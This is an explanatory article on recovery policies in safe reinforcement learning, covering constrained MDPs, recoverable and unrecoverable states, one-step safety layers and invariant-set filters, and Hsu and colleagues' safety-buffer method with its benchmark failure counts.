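# Recovery policies in safe reinforcement learning: short action histories and one-step corrections

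## What it means for a learning agent to recover

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should also avoid doing damage, both during training and afterwards. Recovery means bringing the agent back after it has left the states its designers want it to stay in, but before it has done any damage.

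Suppose a wheeled robot carries parcels through a warehouse. Ten times a second, it reads its state (its position, heading and speed) and takes an action, such as accelerating, braking or turning. The dynamics, which depend on the motors, wheels and floor, determine the next state. A policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state, and today it is usually a neural network. After every step the robot receives a reward, say 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode (one run from start to finish). This setup is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

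Rewarding deliveries does little to keep the robot from hitting the shelves, so designers add a second number, the cost. Many benchmarks set the cost to 1 for each step that breaks a rule and 0 for every other step. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) instead uses a graded cost, which is 0 in a safe state, 1 at a failure such as a collision, and between 0 and 1 when the agent is in danger. The policy trained to earn the reward is called the task policy, and it chooses the agent's actions unless something overrides it.

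### Why a limit on average cost is not enough

The usual way to combine the two numbers is the constrained Markov decision process. The designer sets a cost budget $B$, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\Big] \le B,$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the episodes that the policy produces.

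That average can stay within budget even when some episodes far exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but those ten episodes each reach four times the budget. The paper reports the same pattern in trained policies. On a navigation task with hazards, a standard algorithm called constrained policy optimization had a mean cost of 19 against the budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9, compared with about 25 for less conservative algorithms.

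*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) contrasts the limit on expected cost with two stricter ones. A chance constraint requires the agent to stay safe for the whole episode with at least a stated probability, and a hard limit must hold at every step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the unused part of an episode's budget into a cost threshold for the next action.

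None of these limits specifies how the robot should return to safety. If danger is rare, the action a trained policy takes there barely affects the average cost, so training has little signal for improving it. A limit on each step applies at the moment of danger, but a robot well inside the danger zone may have no action that gets it out within a tenth of a second. Every available action then breaks the limit, and the designer still has to decide which one the robot should take.

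### Four kinds of state

The states can be divided into four groups. The safe set contains the states in which the designers want the agent to stay, and the failure states are those it must never reach. The remaining states form the danger zone, which has two parts. A state in the danger zone is recoverable if some sequence of allowed actions leads from it back to the safe set without a failure. The rest are unrecoverable, even though the agent has not yet failed.

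A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is in that last group. The example comes from Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, who also work out where the boundary lies for a vehicle heading straight at an obstacle. A vehicle with speed $v$ and maximum braking $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. If it is now at distance $d$, the room left after an emergency stop is

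$$m = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Call $m$ the stopping margin. Suppose the warehouse robot is in an aisle too narrow to turn in, and its designers want it always to be able to stop a full metre short of the shelf at the end. Then the safe set is every state with $m$ of at least 1 metre. Between 0 and 1 metre the robot is in danger but can recover. At zero or below it will hit the shelf whatever it does. Here is the same robot at the same distance, 1.2 metres from the shelf:

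| Speed towards the shelf | Brakes at full strength (1 m/s²) | Brakes at half strength (0.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | margin 1.08 m, safe set | margin 0.95 m, recoverable |
| 1.2 m/s | margin 0.48 m, recoverable | margin −0.24 m, collision certain |
| 2.0 m/s | margin −0.80 m, collision certain | margin −2.80 m, collision certain |

The robot's group depends on its speed and the strength of its brakes, as well as its distance from the shelf. A policy that only ever uses half the available braking has the same effect as weak brakes, so a state that is recoverable at all may not be recoverable under a particular policy. In the middle row, recovery begins with twelve steps of full braking, and the robot gets closer to the shelf during every one of them. It then has to reverse for about ten more steps to return to the safe set.

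Control engineers often use "safe set" in a wider sense. Hobbs and colleagues define the largest achievable safe set as every state from which the system can still avoid failure forever, so the robot with 0.48 metres to spare would count as safe. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compute such sets for a small race car with bounded acceleration and steering, and get a different region of the track for each speed. Under the narrower sense, recovery happens in a strip of dangerous but recoverable states around the safe set.

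*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) calls a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding damage from there, and critical if the agent can still avoid damage but has at least one action that would remove that possibility. A policy is safe if it takes only safe actions in safe states and leads from every critical state back to a safe one in finitely many steps, without damage on the way. Requiring a guarantee is demanding when outcomes are partly random, because even a small unavoidable risk of damage makes a state supercritical.

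A test case with a simplified gas turbine shows that a system can be far below its damage limit and still be unable to avoid damage. More fuel gives more power but makes the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. The controller can change the fuel level by 0.05 per step. Each step multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel level (down to a small minimum), so the humming grows whenever fuel is above 0.5. Suppose fuel is at 0.9, where only humming above 10 counts as damage. If the humming is at 0.7, the controller can still recover, but only by cutting fuel at every step. The humming climbs for seven steps, to nearly 7, before it levels off and falls. If the humming is at 0.8, no sequence of actions can prevent damage. The damage limit drops as fuel is cut, and even if the controller cuts fuel at every step, the humming exceeds the limit of about 7.5 by the time fuel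 reaches 0.55.

A designer can usually list the failures but not the irrecoverable states, from which failure is inevitable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022), the engineer specifies only which states are violations, because identifying the irrecoverable ones would take knowledge of the dynamics. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) explains that, in systems without randomness, the dynamics and the list of failures together determine which states are irrecoverable. Thomas and colleagues also assume that failure follows an irrecoverable state within a bounded number of steps. For a car, the time it takes to brake to a standstill limits how far ahead anyone needs to look.

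### What the designer has to decide

A recovery mechanism needs a rule for when to intervene. Hsu and colleagues' mechanism intervenes when the graded cost of the current state reaches 0.5. Every such trigger involves a trade-off, because the agent may have no time to react if the danger zone is too thin and may learn to be timid if it is too thick. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a filter that monitors the stopping margin and, when it falls below a threshold, blends the policy's command with braking in a fixed ratio. Most filters instead either leave the action alone or override it completely, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026).

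Methods also differ in where the replacement action comes from. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) sort the methods that verify each action in advance into three groups. Replacement methods swap a rejected action for a random verified one or for the output of a failsafe controller. Projection methods execute the verified action closest to the one the agent proposed. Masking methods prevent the agent from choosing unverified actions. Replacement did best on average in their tests on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All of these methods need at least one verified action and a model of the system good enough to verify actions with. Without such a model, the action has to come from another source, such as a memory of what worked before or a second policy trained for the purpose.

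A recovery policy may replace the agent's actions for one step or many. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter jet passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a dive. Hobbs and colleagues recount how its automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This took a sequence of control inputs, since no single input would have been enough. The length of the override is separate from the horizon of the check, which is the number of future steps the check covers. A shield, a component that checks each proposed action, may simulate a long braking manoeuvre by a backup policy just to decide whether to allow the next action.

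A recovery system also needs a rule for when to return control to the task policy. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which keep control until some release condition holds, from unlatched ones, which return it as soon as the system is back in the safe set. An unlatched mechanism would release the warehouse robot at a stopping margin of exactly 1 metre, and a task policy heading for the shelf would drive it straight back into danger. Wang and colleagues warn of the rapid switching that results, which they call chatter. A latched mechanism might keep control until the margin reaches 1.5 metres, though this would slow deliveries somewhat.

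The last decision concerns what the task policy learns from being overridden. If the rescue carries no penalty, training does little to stop the task policy from heading for the shelf. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, reducing the reward at each intervention improved training. Which action the training data record also matters. If the task policy proposed accelerating but the recovery mechanism braked, pairing the good outcome with the proposed action teaches the task policy that accelerating towards a shelf is harmless.

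### Stored actions, recent actions and plans

An action history is the list of actions an agent took over the last few steps, and designers use it in two different ways.

One way to use a successful recovery is to store it for reuse. For example, if a robot once got out of a blocked corner by braking for six steps, reversing for five and turning for four, a designer can save those fifteen actions and have the robot repeat them in a similar corner.

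The other use of a short action history is to feed the recent actions to the policy as an extra input. Suppose the motors respond three steps late and the robot has just sent three braking commands. Its speed does not reflect them yet, so a policy that receives only the speed may brake far too hard. A policy that also receives the last three commands can allow for them. The history here only supplies information that the sensors don't, and the robot does not repeat any of the recorded actions.

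A plan, by contrast, concerns actions the agent has not yet taken and relies on a prediction of where they would lead. Thomas and colleagues, for example, use a learned dynamics model to simulate ten steps ahead and penalise the failures it predicts. The literature uses the term loosely. Hsu and colleagues call their method "action planning", although it looks up past actions and makes no predictions.

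Hsu and colleagues' method looks up a single action in a safety buffer, a memory of actions that each brought the agent out of danger in one step. In their conclusion, they concede that a one-step recovery action "may not be sufficient for some complex situations" and propose storing a short history of actions instead. That leaves open when one corrected action is enough and what should replace it when it is not.

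## Deciding whether a one-step correction is enough

A one-step correction replaces the agent's current action after judging only its immediate result. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) proposed an influential version called the safety layer, which adjusts each action after the policy chooses it and before the machine executes it. They had in mind data-centre cooling and robots, where an operator wants to keep a measurable quantity, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall, within a limit at every step, even while the agent is learning.

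### The safety layer

The layer first predicts the reading one step ahead. Let $\bar c(s)$ be the reading in state $s$, and let $C$ be the limit it must not exceed. If the agent takes action $a$ and reaches state $s'$, the layer's model is

$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a .$$

The vector $g(s)$ has one entry for each component of the action, which measures how strongly that component moves the reading. A small neural network computes the vector from the state. Dalal and colleagues fitted this network before training, using single steps from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, so they didn't need to know how any earlier controller behaved.

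Given the policy's proposal $\mu$, the layer looks for the closest action that keeps the predicted reading within the limit:

$$\min_{a}\ \tfrac12\,\|a-\mu\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a \le C .$$

If $\mu$ already satisfies the constraint, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the best action lies on the boundary, where the predicted reading equals $C$. Because the model is linear in the action, that boundary is flat, and the shortest way to a flat surface runs along its perpendicular, which here is the direction of $g(s)$. The corrected action must therefore be $\mu$ minus some multiple $\lambda$ of $g(s)$. Putting this into the boundary equation gives

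$$a^{*}=\mu-\lambda\,g(s), \qquad \lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\bar c(s)+g(s)^{\top}\mu-C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right\}.$$

The numerator is the predicted overshoot, and the denominator measures how strongly the action affects the prediction. Suppose a ball is at position 0.85 and must not pass 0.9. The action sets the ball's velocity for 0.1 s, so $g = 0.1$. If the policy proposes a velocity of 2, the predicted position is 1.05, the overshoot is 0.15, and $\lambda$ is 0.15/0.01 = 15. The layer lowers the velocity to 2 − 15 × 0.1 = 0.5, which takes the ball exactly to 0.9.

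The formula depends on several assumptions. With more than one limit, the layer computes $\lambda$ for each and applies only the largest correction. This is correct if at most one limit binds at a time, which Dalal and colleagues consider reasonable for obstacles because usually only one is closest. They also assume that some action satisfies the constraint. The optimisation puts no bounds on the action, so the formula can return a command stronger than the motors can carry out. The model also has no term for motion that continues by itself, so if $a = 0$, it predicts that the reading will not change. This is true of a ball whose velocity the agent sets directly but false for a vehicle that coasts.

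To allow for inertia, Dalal and colleagues set the limits slightly inside the real boundaries. In their two Ball tasks, the agent set a ball's velocity inside an interval or a cube of side 1, and the layer began correcting 0.1 from each boundary. In their two Spaceship tasks, one of which used a corridor 1 unit wide, the agent controlled thrust and the gap was 0.05. With the layer, the agent never broke a limit in ten training runs of each task. Penalising the agent for getting close to the boundaries left many violations at all six penalty distances they tried. In the Spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target.

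A later test on other robots went much worse. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added the same layer to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, in eight navigation and pushing tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark. The cost per episode was between 69% and 108% of PPO's cost without the layer. They attribute this partly to the linear model, which is inaccurate when the dynamics are strongly nonlinear, but more to the choice of reading, because a limit on distance does not guarantee that any action can lower the cost. In one unsafe state, they mapped the whole range of driving and turning commands and found that every command worsened a distance-based measure of danger.

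### A car for which every action passes

A one-step check can fail even with a perfect model and simple dynamics. For example, suppose a car is driving at 4 m/s towards a wall 3 m away and chooses an acceleration $u$ between −2 and 2 m/s² every 0.5 s. Its check predicts the next position exactly and rejects an action only if the car would be at or past the wall when the step ends. The car covers $4 \times 0.5 + \tfrac12 u \times 0.5^2 = 2 + 0.125u$ metres in one step.

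| Action | Distance left | New speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 0.75 m | 5 m/s | 6.25 m |
| Coast | 1.00 m | 4 m/s | 4.00 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 1.25 m | 3 m/s | 2.25 m |

Every action passes the check, although the car is already certain to crash. Stopping from 4 m/s takes $v^2/(2a)$ = 4 m, but the wall is only 3 m away. If the car brakes fully from the start, it hits the wall one second later at 2 m/s. If it accelerates first, the check rejects every available action at the next step. A correction formula without actuator limits would then return a braking command of 14 m/s², seven times what the brakes can deliver. Even with that much braking, the car would go through the wall and come back to it within the half-second step. The formula would still allow this because the check tests only the end of each step.

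Shorter time steps make the problem worse because each step covers less of the future. With steps of 0.1 s, the same check would allow full acceleration until the car was about 0.4 m from the wall.

A gap like Dalal and colleagues' can fix this if it is wide enough. Suppose the car's top speed is 4 m/s, and the check keeps it at least 4 m from the wall and brakes fully when no action can maintain that distance. The car can then always stop in time. But it must stay 4 m away even when it is moving slowly, and a car with a top speed of 8 m/s would need a 16 m gap. The 0.05 gap in the Spaceship tasks was evidently wide enough for the speeds those agents reached.

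Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, give a counterexample in which the agent knows the dynamics exactly and nothing is random. The state has two parts, $p$ and $q$, and only $p$ has a limit, which is 1. The agent chooses $u$, and one step changes the state to

$$p' = \tfrac12\,p + q, \qquad q' = u .$$

The system starts at $p = 1/2$, $q = 0$, and the agent picks $u = 1$. The next state is $p = 1/4$, $q = 1$, well within the limit of 1. One step later, $p$ is 1/8 + 1 = 9/8, which exceeds the limit. The agent's second action can't prevent this, because each action enters $q$ first and affects $p$ only a step later. A two-step check would have capped the first action at 7/8.

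Both papers used data-centre cooling as a motivating case. Dalal and colleagues expected actions in such systems to have fairly short-term consequences, so adjusting one or a few of them would be enough. Lu and colleagues instead checked whole trajectories. They started from an action known to be safe, such as running the fans and water flow at high settings, and looked for a range of actions around it from which the agent could pick any sequence without breaking a limit. In their experiments, this had to hold for 20 steps of 30 seconds each.

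### Why one step can be enough for ever

The only change the car's check needs is to require a positive stopping margin (the room left after an emergency stop) instead of some distance to the wall after the next step. Suppose the car is 8 m from the wall and moving toward it at 4 m/s. After one step at full acceleration, it would be 5.75 m from the wall but need 6.25 m to stop, so the new check rejects that action and lowers the acceleration to about 1.63 m/s². The check still looks one step ahead and changes one action, but now the car never hits the wall.

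This works because full braking leaves the stopping margin unchanged. After the car has braked for a time $t$, its distance to the wall has fallen by $vt - \tfrac12 at^2$, and its stopping distance has fallen by the same amount. If the margin is positive now, full braking keeps it positive, so at least one action always passes the check.

The general argument is by induction. Let $K$ be a set of states that contains no failures, and suppose that every state in $K$ has at least one available action leading to another state in $K$. Then $K$ is an invariant set. Suppose also that the agent starts in $K$ and a filter allows only actions that lead to states in $K$. If the agent is in $K$ at step $t$, the filter can allow at least one action, and every action it allows leads to a state in $K$ at step $t+1$. The agent therefore never fails.

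Hobbs and colleagues call the largest invariant set within the constraints the viability kernel. In a system without randomness, a one-step check that uses this set rejects only actions that lead to states from which failure is unavoidable, so no safe check could allow more, even one that plans further ahead.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as safe if some policy can keep the constraints satisfied forever afterwards. Its filter picks the closest safe action, as the safety layer does, but in the paper's experiments the constraints come from robust invariant sets, which allow for disturbances. Control barrier functions, including those built from a backup policy, express a similar condition as an inequality.

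Results from Zhao and colleagues' own filter are some evidence that the choice of danger measure matters. Their measure combines the distance to an obstacle with the speed of approach, much as the stopping margin does. They use the robot's acceleration limits to set the weight on speed so that every state has an action that passes the filter. In the eight tasks where the safety layer did badly, this filter had zero cost and earned on average 95% of the reward of the other safe learning methods. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the measure, though, because the filter also tried out its candidate actions in the simulator, while the safety layer relied on a learned linear model.

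An exact safety critic works for the same reason as an invariant set. For each action, it gives the lowest achievable probability of ever failing afterwards. If that probability is zero, the next state must also have a zero-risk action, so a filter that allows only zero-risk actions never runs out of them. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes a filter that overrides the controller only at the boundary of the states from which failure is unavoidable. The filter prevents collisions, but its commands jump between the actuator limits, which makes the control jittery.

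The checks therefore failed because of what they measure about the next state. Choosing one action at a time does no harm if the measure already accounts for everything that could follow.

### What breaks the argument

Most designers have to learn the critic from data, and then a single wrongly approved action can take the agent out of $K$, where the induction no longer applies. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no intrinsic guarantees for reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, still got good results by training a second policy to edit the task policy's actions. It uses a critic of all future cost, so it can step in long before the agent reaches a state it cannot get out of. In Safety Gym and car-racing tasks, violations fell to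 as few as one in 2,000 steps, though an exact critic with a zero-risk rule would have allowed none. On some tasks, violations were up to 200 times fewer than for an unconstrained learner with similar reward.

Even with an exact critic, small risks accepted at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose the filter allows any action with at most a 1% chance of eventual failure. The task policy may then take a new 1% risk at every step, and over 100 steps the probability of failure reaches $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) gives each step its own tolerance and bounds the total risk by the sum of these tolerances.

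A critic with a limited horizon has less to learn. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train one to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will avoid failures, such as falls, for the next $H$ steps. They correct the action with almost the same formula as the safety layer's. The main difference is an extra term in the denominator, which weakens the correction when predictions from several copies of the critic differ. They trained the robot on flat ground, then also tested it with stronger pushes and on uneven ground. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, was the best compromise. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and the filter tended to be too cautious.

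A one-step constraint is enough if the barrier function meets the invariance condition, because a valid barrier function already accounts for all future steps. Ju and colleagues' criticism that one-step constraints are myopic is fair for barrier functions that fail this condition. Their own critic can still miss a fall that is certain but more than half a second away. Filters that plan several steps ahead also need a long enough horizon. When braking is the fallback, the horizon must exceed the stopping time, according to *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026). For the car at 4 m/s, the stopping time is 2 s, or four steps.

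As with the warehouse robot, weak brakes reduce the number of states from which the car can recover, so a check designed for full-strength brakes will pass some states from which the car will crash. If the sensors cannot detect the cause, such as a wet floor, the same readings can come from a recoverable or an unrecoverable state, and the check has to treat both as unrecoverable. Delay also leaves fewer recoverable states, because a car whose brakes respond one step late travels another 2 m before it starts to slow.

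The time between actions also matters. Zhao and colleagues applied a rule designed for continuous control to a simple simulated robot that acts every 0.01 s. The measure of danger should have fallen steadily, but partway through the run it jumped to a large positive value.

The induction also requires the agent to start inside $K$. Designers often use an invariant set smaller than the viability kernel, and a push or a model error can put the agent outside that set. The Gaussian-process paper illustrates this with two trajectories that start outside the invariant set but within the constraints. The backup policy brings one back, while the other breaks a constraint.

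Repeated one-step corrections can sometimes bring an agent back from outside the safe set. For linear systems, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds a second, larger invariant set, and from anywhere in it the filter steers the state back towards the smaller one. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it sets no limit on the number of steps this takes. Zhao and colleagues require their measure of danger to fall at every step, which brings the robot back in finite time. The required decrease shrinks to zero when a robot circles an obstacle at a constant distance, so they had to add a rule that makes the robot change its speed or turn in that case.

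A system can still fail before it returns to safety, even if its measured danger is falling. In the earlier example of the car 3 m from the wall, danger can be measured as $2.5v - d$, a simplified form of Zhao and colleagues' measure. Under full braking, this value falls from 7 to 6.25 and then to 5, when the car hits the wall.

### Three meanings of "one-step"

The term "one-step" can refer to the prediction, the objective or the memory, and papers often don't make clear which they mean.

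A one-step check covers only the immediate result of an action. The safety layer works this way, and the approach is still in use. *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) counts an action as safe if it does not lead to an immediate violation. In Safety Gym, its method had a lower cost than PPO, TRPO (another standard algorithm), and versions of both that penalise cost. One-step prediction can therefore reduce violations considerably, but it gives no reason to reject an action that leads to a state like the car's.

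A method with a one-step objective optimises only the current action, even if its constraint covers the whole future. The filters of Markgraf et al., Zhao et al. and Ju et al. work this way. If the constraint describes an invariant set, the one-step objective does not reduce safety, but it may reduce reward, because the safe action closest to the current proposal is not always the best one for the task later.

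With one step of memory, the method stores only single-action recoveries, as Hsu and colleagues' safety buffer does. If an agent gets out of danger by braking for four steps, the buffer stores only the fourth action, which ends the danger. A better safety critic would not supply the three missing actions.

### A test for builders

A builder can test whether a one-step correction is enough in a simulator that includes the real actuator limits and delays. The test also needs either a strong recovery manoeuvre, such as full braking, or a search over action sequences.

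1. Sample states that the check approves, especially ones that barely pass, and include the highest speeds and weakest brakes the machine is likely to have. From each state, try the whole range of actions. If at least one always passes the check again, and the approved states contain no failures, one-step correction is probably enough for an agent that starts inside the approved set. Sampling can miss a rare dead end, so this is evidence and not a proof. The car's distance check fails this test straight away, because no action passes at 0.75 m and 5 m/s. Its stopping-margin check passes, because full braking is always available.

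2. From each dead end, run the recovery manoeuvre or the search for at least as long as the machine takes to stop. If nothing avoids failure, the check has approved an unrecoverable state, and the builder should change what it measures, for example by including speed. A longer recovery would start too late to help. If something does avoid failure, the state may be recoverable even though the check rejects every action there, so add it to the states for the next part of the test.

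3. Start the agent in danger-zone states that a push, a sensor error or a bad action could plausibly cause, and apply the one-step rule over and over. If the agent gets back to the safe set without a failure, repeated single corrections are enough for those states. If it fails or gets stuck where the search finds a way back, it needs a recovery sequence. If the search finds no way back either, the builder has to keep the agent from getting there in the first place.

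## Storing single recovery actions in a safety buffer

Hsu and colleagues presented the safety buffer at ICRA, a robotics conference, in 2022. They based it on the idea that people often get out of a dangerous situation by repeating what worked in a similar one. The method needs no model of the dynamics and no safety critic. It works with any on-policy learning algorithm (one that learns only from data collected by its current policy), such as PPO or TRPO.

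### The algorithm line by line

The designer supplies a graded cost $c$, a danger threshold of 0.5, and a feature function $b$ that picks out the parts of the state that matter for safety.

1. Start with a policy and an empty buffer, and train the policy for a few epochs (rounds of collecting data and learning from it).
2. At each step $t$, let the policy propose an action $a_t$, and compute the features $b_t$ of the current state.
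3. If the cost $c_t$ is below 0.5, execute the proposal. Otherwise, look in the buffer first and execute the action that the lookup returns.
4. Compare the costs before and after the step. If the step ended the danger, add an entry to the buffer.
5. At the end of each episode, sort all the entries into clusters again.
6. At the end of each epoch, update the policy with the usual PPO or TRPO step. The buffer keeps its entries, although the learning algorithm throws away the rest of its data.

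The storing rule in the fourth line is strict:

$$\text{store } (b_t,\,a_t,\,r_t) \quad\text{only if}\quad c_t \ge 0.5 \ \text{ and }\ c_{t+1} < 0.5 .$$

$r_t$ is the reward for that one step. The buffer does not store an action that lowers the cost from 0.9 to 0.6, or one that stops the cost from rising.

The clustering uses k-means, a standard method. It starts with $k$ centres in the space of features, assigns every entry to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its entries. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Hsu and colleagues set $k$ to the square root of the number of entries, so a buffer with 100 entries has ten clusters of about ten entries each.

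To look up an action, the algorithm finds the cluster that the current features belong to and collects the set $A$ of actions stored there. The agent executes the policy's proposed action if it is in $A$, and otherwise executes the action in $A$ with the highest stored reward. Suppose a cluster contains "turn left" with a reward of 0.5 and "reverse" with a reward of −0.1. If the policy proposes reversing, the agent reverses, because that has worked before. If the policy proposes driving straight, the agent turns left.

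With continuous actions, such as motor commands, a proposed action almost never exactly matches a stored one. Hsu and colleagues therefore divide the action space into a grid to find approximate matches. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of motors. For a robot hand with 20 motors, even three intervals per motor give about 3.5 billion cells, so a match is unlikely unless the policy already acts much as it did in earlier recoveries.

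The algorithm does not specify which action to use in the policy update after a replacement. PPO and TRPO are designed for actions chosen by the policy itself, and the policy might hardly ever choose a retrieved action. *Recovery RL* (2020) uses a learned recovery policy to override the task policy, but trains the task policy on its own proposed action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, which estimates how good actions are, on the executed action.

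### Six tasks and four kinds of rival

Hsu and colleagues tested the buffer on six simulated tasks. Three were modified navigation environments from Safety Gym, the benchmark suite that Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent had to reach a goal among fixed traps, push a box to a goal among fixed traps, or survive among moving traps. It chose from a small set of moves and failed if it touched a trap. The other three tasks had continuous actions. A robot arm pushed a tall block without toppling it, a robot hand turned a pen without dropping it, and the same hand turned an egg without pressing on it with more than 20 newtons of force.

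The baselines were PPO and TRPO without a safety mechanism, Lagrangian versions of both, constrained policy optimization (CPO), and the intrinsic fear method. A Lagrangian version subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight while the cost is above its limit. The weight takes time to settle, so the agent can fail often early in training.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, which looks at each update for a better policy that is close to the old one and has an expected total cost within the budget. The guarantee is only approximate, and the bound on how far the cost can exceed the budget contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later costs count for less. At a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, that factor is 10,000, so the bound is very loose.

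Intrinsic fear also relies on memory, but it remembers danger instead of recovery. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, wanted to stop agents from forgetting old disasters and repeating them. Whenever the agent fails, their algorithm labels the last $k_r$ states before the failure as dangerous and the earlier states of the episode as safe. A neural network $F$ learns to estimate from these labels how likely a state is to lead to failure within $k_r$ steps. Its estimate then lowers the learning target for $Q$, the agent's estimate of the value of each action:

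$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s') .$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent learns to avoid states that came shortly before past failures, but nothing overrides its actions when it is in danger.

$k_r$ must be large enough to give the agent time to react. Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius on Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. On the bad runs, the network predicted danger only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole from falling, so they used a radius of 20. They also prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty lowers average reward by at most $\lambda$ times the share of time that the best policy spends in danger. That share may be large, and the guarantee weak, when the traps lie between the agent and its goal.

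Later methods also keep a memory of danger. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an extra cost to states that resemble recently visited unsafe ones. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) use a neural network with its own memory to produce a similar penalty.

### Failures during training

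The table shows each method's total failures during training. A value of 1.00 is the total for the worst method on that task, which was always plain PPO or plain TRPO.

| Task | PPO | PPO + Lagrangian | CPO | PPO + buffer | TRPO + buffer | PPO + Lagrangian + buffer | Intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Push a box | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
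| Survive moving traps | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Push a block | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Turn a pen | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Turn an egg | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

In the original, the "PPO + buffer" column is headed "PPO+Lag (Ours)". This is apparently a mistake, because another column already gives different results for PPO with a Lagrangian penalty, and the text lists PPO with the buffer as one of the three new versions.

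The buffer cut PPO's failures by 54% to 95%, depending on the task. It also helped the Lagrangian version of PPO on five tasks, but made no difference on the pen task. Hsu and colleagues report that the learning curves show the same benefit early in training, when the Lagrangian methods fail most, and that PPO with the buffer had the best overall balance of reward and failures.

Other results count against the method. With the pen, CPO had fewer failures than any of the three versions with a buffer. With the block, it had fewer than all but the version that combined the buffer with a Lagrangian penalty. Intrinsic fear had the fewest failures on the goal and box tasks, although it earned the lowest reward on the goal task. Hsu and colleagues explain that intrinsic fear makes the agent too cautious because it labels every state shortly before a failure as dangerous, which teaches the agent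 that such states always end badly. Among moving traps, though, intrinsic fear had more than ten times as many failures as PPO with the buffer.

The learning curves average only three training runs, each with a different random seed. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured the effect of the number of seeds on a newer set of safety tasks. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% of the mean to either side with three seeds and 22% with five. If the results of Hsu and colleagues vary as much, the difference between 0.12 and 0.15 on the egg is too small to be meaningful. The drop from 1.00 to 0.05 among moving traps is far too large to be noise.

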